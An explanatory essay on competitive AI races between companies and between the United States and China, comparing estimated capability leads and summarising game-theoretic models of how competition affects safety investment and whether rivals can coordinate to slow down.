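# AI races between companies and states, and whether a leader can check its rivals' systems

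## What an AI race is and what it means to lead one

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI, in which each developer or state gains by being ahead and so has reason to move faster than it otherwise would. The leading companies are American and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which compete for customers, investors and researchers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. The race between states is mainly between the United States and China, which are competing for military power and political influence as well as money.

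A government can bind every company on its territory to the same safety rule, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it, but no authority can bind states in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to this difficulty in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The race between states thus weakens the regulation that could restrain the race between companies. Anthropic, itself a competitor, similarly warns in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the United States and China, that near-parity would press firms in both countries to release models faster and with less testing, and could make governments reluctant to step in.

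Competitors may skimp on safety investment, meaning the time, money and computing power they spend, and the releases they forgo, to lower the risk from their own systems. A company that holds a finished model back for three months of tests pays for the testers and the chips and loses three months of sales. Rendall and colleagues hold that disregarding safety makes it faster and easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. If they are right, the least careful developer starts with an advantage.

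States may also be racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. This goal has no real commercial counterpart. In the usual account, AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which build better ones again, and whoever starts this process first pulls away from everyone else. Rendall and colleagues report fears that a state with such a lead could find and destroy an adversary's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes even against an AI far beyond human ability, and that other writers expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. Nobody has ever held a decisive strategic advantage through AI, but believing in one can still do harm, because a government that equates second place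 with subjection will accept risks it would refuse for a larger market share.

### Two kinds of game

Competition traps developers in a race only under some conditions, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that developers A and B each choose once between building slowly, with full safety investment, and building fast. The winner gets a prize worth 10 and the loser gets nothing. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning; if only one is fast, it wins for certain. A system built slowly is safe, but one built fast has some chance of causing a disaster, which would cancel the prize. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

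With a 20 percent chance of disaster, the average payoffs are these (A's first, then B's):

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A does better by being fast whatever B does, getting 8 rather than 5 if B is slow and 4 rather than 0 if B is fast. The same holds for B, so both go fast and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had been slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to go fast.

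Now raise the chance of disaster to 60 percent:

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A now gets 4 by rushing and 5 by going slow too, so A would slow down if B did. If B rushes, A still does better by rushing. This is a coordination problem with two equilibria, one where both go slow and one where both rush. The first game turns into the second when the chance of disaster reaches 50 percent, because rushing alone is then worth the same as an even chance of winning safely. The threshold is lower if a disaster is worse than losing the race. If each side loses 10 in a disaster, on top of the cancelled prize, the threshold drops to 25 percent.

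The two games need different remedies. In the coordination problem, if A thinks B will go slow with probability *q*, going slow is worth 5*q* to A and going fast is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should slow down once *q* exceeds two-thirds. Good information about B could be enough to raise *q* above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, such information doesn't help, because A would rush even if it knew that B was going slow. Instead, the players need a penalty for going fast. A penalty slightly above 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and one above 4 makes going slow the better choice whatever the rival does.

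Real developers do not know the chance of disaster, and they disagree about it. If developer A puts it at 20 percent and developer B at 60 percent, A rushes whatever B does, and B, seeing this, rushes too, so one optimist is enough to make both rush. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that even actors who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

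### What a lead is for

A lead is how far one actor's most capable system is ahead of the next actor's, usually measured in months. The leading actor can use its lead in two ways.

One use of a lead is to make time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard because it could later "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. By this reasoning, a lead of seven months allows at most seven months of delay.

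A leader that slows down may lose less than a month of its lead for each month of delay. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When the leader delays a release, the followers have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a case in which American companies hold new models back for six extra months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. A cut in computing power would reduce the US lead, though probably not eliminate it, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

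The other use is to check rivals, on the argument that a careful leader could employ its stronger AI to find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Checking takes three forms:

- **Watching** means gathering information without the rival's consent, for example from satellite pictures of data centres, intercepted messages or spies.
- **Verifying** means inspection by consent, as when two governments agree to let each other's inspectors count chips or examine records of training.
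- **Interfering** means slowing or stopping a project. The mildest measures deny the rival supplies, and the harshest are cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

Watching and verifying provide information that could solve a coordination problem. Interfering is the only one of the three that changes the payoffs by itself, but it risks retaliation. The United States already interferes mildly through export controls that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A leader also has to fit both safety work and checking rivals into the same months of lead. Once it has used its whole lead on safety, it no longer has the stronger system it needs to check anyone, unless the checking has meanwhile held the rival back.

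### How large leads are

Among companies, leads are short. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has stayed there nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 lasted a little over three months, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay since February 2024 at about seven weeks, with 17 changes at the top. A model's stay also ends when the same company releases a better one, as when OpenAI's o3-pro replaced OpenAI's o3 in Epoch AI's table of models that took the lead. A company can therefore lead for longer than the median suggests.

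Points on the index can also be roughly converted into time, since the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a lead of a little over seven weeks at that rate. But Epoch's margins of error for several earlier leading models are about three to five points wide, so a two-point gap may not reflect a real difference. The lead also depended on the field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

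By late November 2026 both companies had newer models and the order was no clearer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On 17 November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini, which scored 60. Nine days later Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on a test of 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they judged it bad at software engineering. First place on such lists is a limited measure of usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's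 work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

The gap between the United States and China is larger and steadier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said "six to nine". Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the lag of open-weight models is a related measure. Mozilla estimated it at three to six months in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian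 countries and American companies have made their models harder to distil. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, but a recent change in the index's method had lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

Other reports from the same autumn put China almost level with the US. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance on 9 October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically equal to Anthropic's best model. These claims conflict with Epoch's less than they seem to, because a percentage depends on the scale of the test, and a few percent can represent several months of work. Easy tests also hide differences. Businessweek asked seven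 models to build a website for a fictitious coffee shop, and most of them built one that worked fully. The difference was in price, $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $48.99 for Claude Fable 5. China may well have caught up for buyers of routine software, but the gap at the frontier is a better guide to who could first build a dangerous system, and the evidence there favours a US lead of half a year or somewhat more.

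Chips explain much of that lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Past trends suggest this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months through distillation. The evidence on distillation is thin, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Similar reasoning underlies Anthropic's claim that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

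### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures compare released models, but a company may have a working system long before it releases it. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure that is the writer's personal estimate.

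An index of public models can miss capabilities that a company shares only privately. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws without human guidance, to selected partners only. These partners were using a capability that the public, and presumably most rivals, could not buy. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos, and regards the jump as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale.

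The lead seen in public models can be larger or smaller than the real one, because companies also have unreleased models. If American companies tested models for longer before release, their public lead would shrink even if their real lead stayed the same or grew. Chinese companies may also not always release models early. Anthropic observes that they seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. A government that plans to use up its lead would need to know how far apart the unreleased systems are, which would require looking inside its rivals' projects.

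### Whether "race" is the right word

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line. It describes a continuing contest for advantage on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and the political stability of the countries that use them. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, complains that talk of a race lumps frontier capability together with talent, electricity and commercial success. For example, people cite the fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States as a sign that it will win, but power is of little use for frontier AI without the advanced chips that China lacks. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

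Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are both racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. American policy is inconsistent, since Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They add that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing, which would be a coordination failure.

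The choice of word affects the payoffs. The tables above give the loser nothing, which fits a race with a finish line and a decisive strategic advantage for whoever crosses it first. If the runner-up in a safe contest instead gets 6 to the winner's 10, two slow developers can each expect 8, and rushing past a slow rival stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 20 percent, rather than 50 percent. Whether to rush therefore depends as much on the payoff for coming second as on the risk of disaster.

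## Why rivals spend less on safety in one-shot models

In the previous section's two tables, the chance of disaster was fixed in advance and each developer could choose only between slow and fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published in a journal in 2016, instead lets each team choose how careful to be and works out how careful teams remain when they compete. Its model is one-shot, meaning that every team chooses its safety level once and nobody can react afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes such games from dynamic ones, in which firms watch each other's progress and respond.

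### How a follower limits the leader's safety

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

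Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower stays behind, the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins and gets just under *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays when

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

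The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than *D*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

The follower also skimps on safety, even though it loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later version of the model, in which the follower's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. In the example with enmity 0.5, this is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal. If the follower were any more careful, the leader would raise its own safety above *D*/*e*, and the follower would then want to overtake.

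The model defines the safety level as the probability of avoiding disaster, and nobody knows what level a real company has chosen, so the 80 percent is not an estimate. The model also measures the lead in units of safety rather than months. A lead of 0.2 means that the follower must give up 20 percentage points of safety to catch up. To convert a seven-month lead into these units, we would have to know how much time a developer gains by dropping its precautions. If safety work takes up only a small part of the follower's budget, dropping all of it may gain very little time. The seven-month lead would then be large in the model's terms, and the leader could be safe.

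### What the teams know about each other

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety when μ is large, but the most reckless team wins when μ is close to 0. They solve the game for *n* teams under three assumptions about what the teams know.

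In the **no-information** case, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real state of AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/μ. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.

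In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. Its equilibrium safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

**Public information.** Everyone knows every capability, and the winner's safety is *D*/*e*, where *D* is now the gap between the two best teams.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for a few sample values:

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
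|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so will probably not change who wins. Beyond that, more information does not always raise the risk, although Armstrong and colleagues claim in their abstract that it does. By their own formulas, with two teams, enmity 0.5 and a skill weight of 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

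As skill matters more in deciding who wins, it becomes more dangerous for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own. When teams know only their own skill, the winner is reckless only if every team happens to be weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as the range of skill widens. When they also know their rivals' skill, two strong teams will race recklessly if they are closely matched, and close matches become rare much more slowly.

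More teams usually mean more risk. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), where μ is the skill weight and *n* the number of teams, so adding teams leaves the leader less room for caution. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of five teams expects to win only one time in five and so bears less of the harm from its own recklessness. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With enmity 0.5 and a skill weight of 5, going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to be careful. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent.

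The race also makes the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff under public information, before anyone knows who is ahead. For two teams with enmity 1 and a skill weight of 1, the expected payoff is 0.17 each. It would be 0.5 each if both teams committed to complete safety.

These results apply only indirectly to a leader that wants to watch its rivals. In the model, either all competitors learn about one another or none do. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse one-sided knowledge, which arises when a leader spies on a rival while hiding its own progress.

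### Luck and danger from the loser

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. With two states, each state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *g* is its lead in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* approaches infinity, the result approaches that of the original model, where the higher score always wins.

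Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains little by cutting precautions when chance mostly decides the outcome. Luck also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added danger in close races outweighs the benefit in uneven ones only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with enmity 0.9 and a skill weight of 1.44, making capabilities public increases the danger only when decisiveness is above about 6.

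Even in a perfectly decisive race, making capabilities public adds almost no risk at those values, since the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49 percent either way. It adds much more when skill matters more. With enmity 1 and a skill weight of 4, the risk is 8 percent if capabilities are private and 23 percent if they are public. The case for secrecy therefore depends on a small lead deciding the race and on skill mattering far more than recklessness, and nobody has measured either for AI.

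Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a state can speed up because it overrates its rival, but weaker evidence about safety, because missile counts do not show how many precautions either side skipped.

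Emery-Xu and colleagues also make the race worse by letting overall safety depend partly on the loser. In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing AI developer also trains and runs dangerous systems. In the no-information case with enmity 1, if both states' safety counts equally, each chooses half as much safety as before (unless the cap of complete safety was limiting its choice). This is because a state that invests in safety loses just as much speed as before but now controls only half of the result.

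### More firms and cheaper chips

Governments cannot easily change the enmity between rivals or the role of luck. They have more influence over how many companies compete and how much computing power each can buy.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely once somebody reaches AGI. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so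 it may as well stay in and hope to win.

This result depends on the assumption that one firm cannot stop the others by leaving the race. It could help explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, and why they ask for rules that bind everyone. But executives who thought the danger was small and the profits large would also build fast, so their behaviour does not confirm the model.

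In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because each firm can spend on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a possible benefit in consolidation, and in a cautious public project that competes with private ones.

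Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, also find that cheaper computing power can help or harm safety, but for a technical reason. In their model, each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of total performance. The effect of cheaper compute depends on three numbers: how strongly safety responds to compute (α), how strongly performance responds to compute (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). When the players are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

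Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a player quadruples its compute for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster improve by about 41 percent. If θ is 2, those odds are cut in half, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for how much harder the system is to control. Nobody knows the value of θ for future AI, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to make chips more expensive. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many sample points but did not prove them.

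In this model, a very large subsidy to one player makes the world safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap compute for safety. A modest subsidy can make the world less safe, even when it goes to the more careful player. If a government helps a player that fears disaster somewhat more than its rival does, the rival may cut its precautions to keep up, and the careful player may not be able to offset the added risk. Helping the less careful player is sometimes safer, because that player then feels less pressure and its cautious rival responds less recklessly.

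The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. Jensen and colleagues point out that this benefit may not hold if players value better AI for its own sake. A subsidised leader would then have a reason to keep spending on performance even with no close rival.

### When unsafe products lose customers

In all these models, recklessness helps a firm win without losing it customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead considers a market where accidents are expensive for the firm that has them. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine. Safety training reduces such accidents, which lowers the agency's costs and helps it take sales from the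 others.

Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Suppose there are five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), and accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training. Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53 percent more safety training than a cartel of the five would choose.

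Although competing firms spend more on safety than a cartel would, adding competitors can lower safety. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level each aims for by about 17 percent, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. Competition also shrinks the profits that pay for safety.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its work benefits every agency, while it is paid only through fees negotiated with each one and so receives only part of the gain. The agencies would sometimes do better by jointly paying for more safety work, but they do not reach such a deal because they bargain separately.

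Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes a single provider, so there is no race to build the strongest model. The result is compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because the harm falls on different people. An embarrassing chatbot mainly harms the firm that runs it, whereas a disaster harms every firm equally, however careful it was. So a company could spend generously to prevent rude or misleading answers and still neglect the risk of losing control of its most capable system.

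### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. Each chooses a share of its compute for research on more capable AI and keeps that share fixed from the time AI automates machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

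Most of the dramatic numbers are inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which presents them as judgements. He assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into this research, then sets the strength of the contest between them so that they choose half. The model therefore cannot confirm that companies race this fast, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. No strength of contest makes companies choose half if the stretch lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

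The gain from slowing down also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan assumes that safety researchers keep learning during the extra months and that training a new model is itself risky. If the danger came only from AI systems in use, and were the same at every level of capability, slower development would increase the total risk because people would be exposed to it for longer.

The models also differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company. He warns that rivals might not slow down at all if the prize were different.

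Sharing discoveries has opposite effects in two of the models. Gan finds that if every company publishes its capability research at once, all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams have equal and publicly known capability, the winner takes no precautions. The results differ because Gan holds safety effort fixed, so companies that share their research have no other way to get ahead, while Armstrong and colleagues let equal teams win by being less careful.

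## When rivals slow down in models of a race over time

In a one-shot model, firms cannot respond to each other's moves. A real company can slow down when it sees a rival do so, and speed up again if it catches the rival breaking a promise. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University published two models in 2026 that allow such responses. Firms can pause and restart in one model, but stopping is permanent in the other.

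### A race against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes two firms that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any moment. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises by *g* units a year. The firms cannot influence *g*. Because *g* lies between 0 and 1, a racing firm's capability always grows faster than the threshold rises.

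A system at or below the threshold is harmless. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster can happen, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It equals λ₀ + φ(*D*), where *D* is the more advanced firm's distance above the threshold, λ₀ is a jump at the threshold, and φ(*D*) stays level or grows with *D*. The danger comes from having such a system, so a pause does not end it until safety has caught up.

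A firm with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* earns profits at the rate exp(α*x* − β*y*). Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*, which must be larger than α − β, and development costs nothing.

Suppose that both firms are exactly at the threshold and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. They can pace, which here means advancing at speed *g*. Their profits then grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without any risk, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race instead, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) times its current profit. Comparing the two, pacing is at least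 as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, profits grow by 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent under pacing, so pacing pays once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year.

The 5 percent threshold depends heavily on how profitable progress is. If racing together raised profits by 50 percent a year, the hazard would have to reach 25 percent before pacing became more profitable than racing. The firms also count only their own lost profits as a cost of disaster. If they cared about harm to others, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

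### Three regions

Both firms may prefer pacing and still end up racing, so comparing payoffs is not enough to predict what they will do. Fudenberg and Koh test two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The firm ahead may continue for a while, but then it waits for its rival, and once they are level both pace along the threshold. The follower's racing adds no danger, because the follower stays behind the frontier.

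With a constant hazard the results are as follows. The example takes α as 0.30 and β as 0.20.

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of payoffs. A firm can always get the racing payoff by racing, since its rival cannot go any faster, so it will not pace if pacing gives it less.

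The upper cutoff depends on whether a leader at the threshold would slow down even if its rival never does. While the leader goes at speed *g* rather than full speed, it gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard λ. When λ is larger than (1 − *g*)α, the leader slows down whatever its rival does, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the firms face the coordination problem from the first section. Both would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In a numerical case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a small lead paces against a rival that always races, and resumes racing once the rival has caught up. The firm gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

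Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms pace only if safety can catch up soon enough. With a hazard of 10 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing at the threshold is worth 10 times current annual profit, and racing is worth 6.7 times. Firms that are level with each other but above the threshold will pause for safety to catch up if the wait is no longer than about 3.2 years. If the wait would be longer, firms in this model never stop racing, although an agreement could have held earlier, when safety research was less far behind.

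Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms then give up less growth by pacing. In the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Threats do not help much with the lower cutoff. The firms could agree to pace, and to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which again means at or above the 5 percent line. Fudenberg and Koh also show that below that line all-out racing is the only possible outcome, whatever threats the firms make, but only if the firms discount the future very heavily. With the α and β used here, the discount rate and the hazard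 would have to add up to more than 130 percent a year. Between the cutoffs, firms that remember past behaviour can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so successful cooperation between companies is not always safe for everyone else.

### Hidden models make pacing harder

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. But companies often keep their best AI systems internal for months, as the first section described. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes this delay in a variant of its model, where a new system earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag *L*.

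A firm that secretly races while its rival holds to a slower pace builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the slower pace as a fraction of full speed and *L* is the lag before the rival finds out. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is one year, the lead is six months of full-speed work. The rival then races too but can't catch up, so the cheating firm keeps earning higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

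The model's formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can survive. With the values used above (*r* = 0.15, α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and *g* = 0.5), the limit is about one year if the hazard is 6 percent, just over three years if it is 8 percent and almost six years if it is 10 percent. Above 15 percent, pacing survives any lag. Delays of a few months would therefore matter only if the hazard were barely high enough to justify pacing. But AI may well move faster than these values suggest. If profits, discounting and the hazard all ran five times as fast, the one-year limit would shrink to about ten weeks.

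Firms can gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This shortens the lag before a rival responds, so a firm that knows this has less to gain from cheating. But the variant treats a system as harmless until its release, so it leaves out accidents with unreleased systems. If those accidents are a large part of the danger, the case for early disclosure is stronger than the variant implies.

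### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes two assumptions. First, both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Second, the danger comes from developing new systems, while existing ones are safe, as if there were a tripwire at an unknown point ahead. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

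A firm whose rival has already stopped will stop too once the hazard rate exceeds the rate at which further progress would increase its profit. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the first point at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same point. When firms see each other's stops immediately, no equilibrium takes the technology past this ceiling. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so it won't fall behind, whereas continuing would expose it to more danger than the progress is worth.

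There is also a lower bound, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had stopped at the start. In one example, two firms divide a growing market according to their relative capability. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by about half each year. By the formulas for this example, the lower bound is at 1.9 years and the ceiling is at 3.5 years, and in one equilibrium both firms continue to the ceiling.

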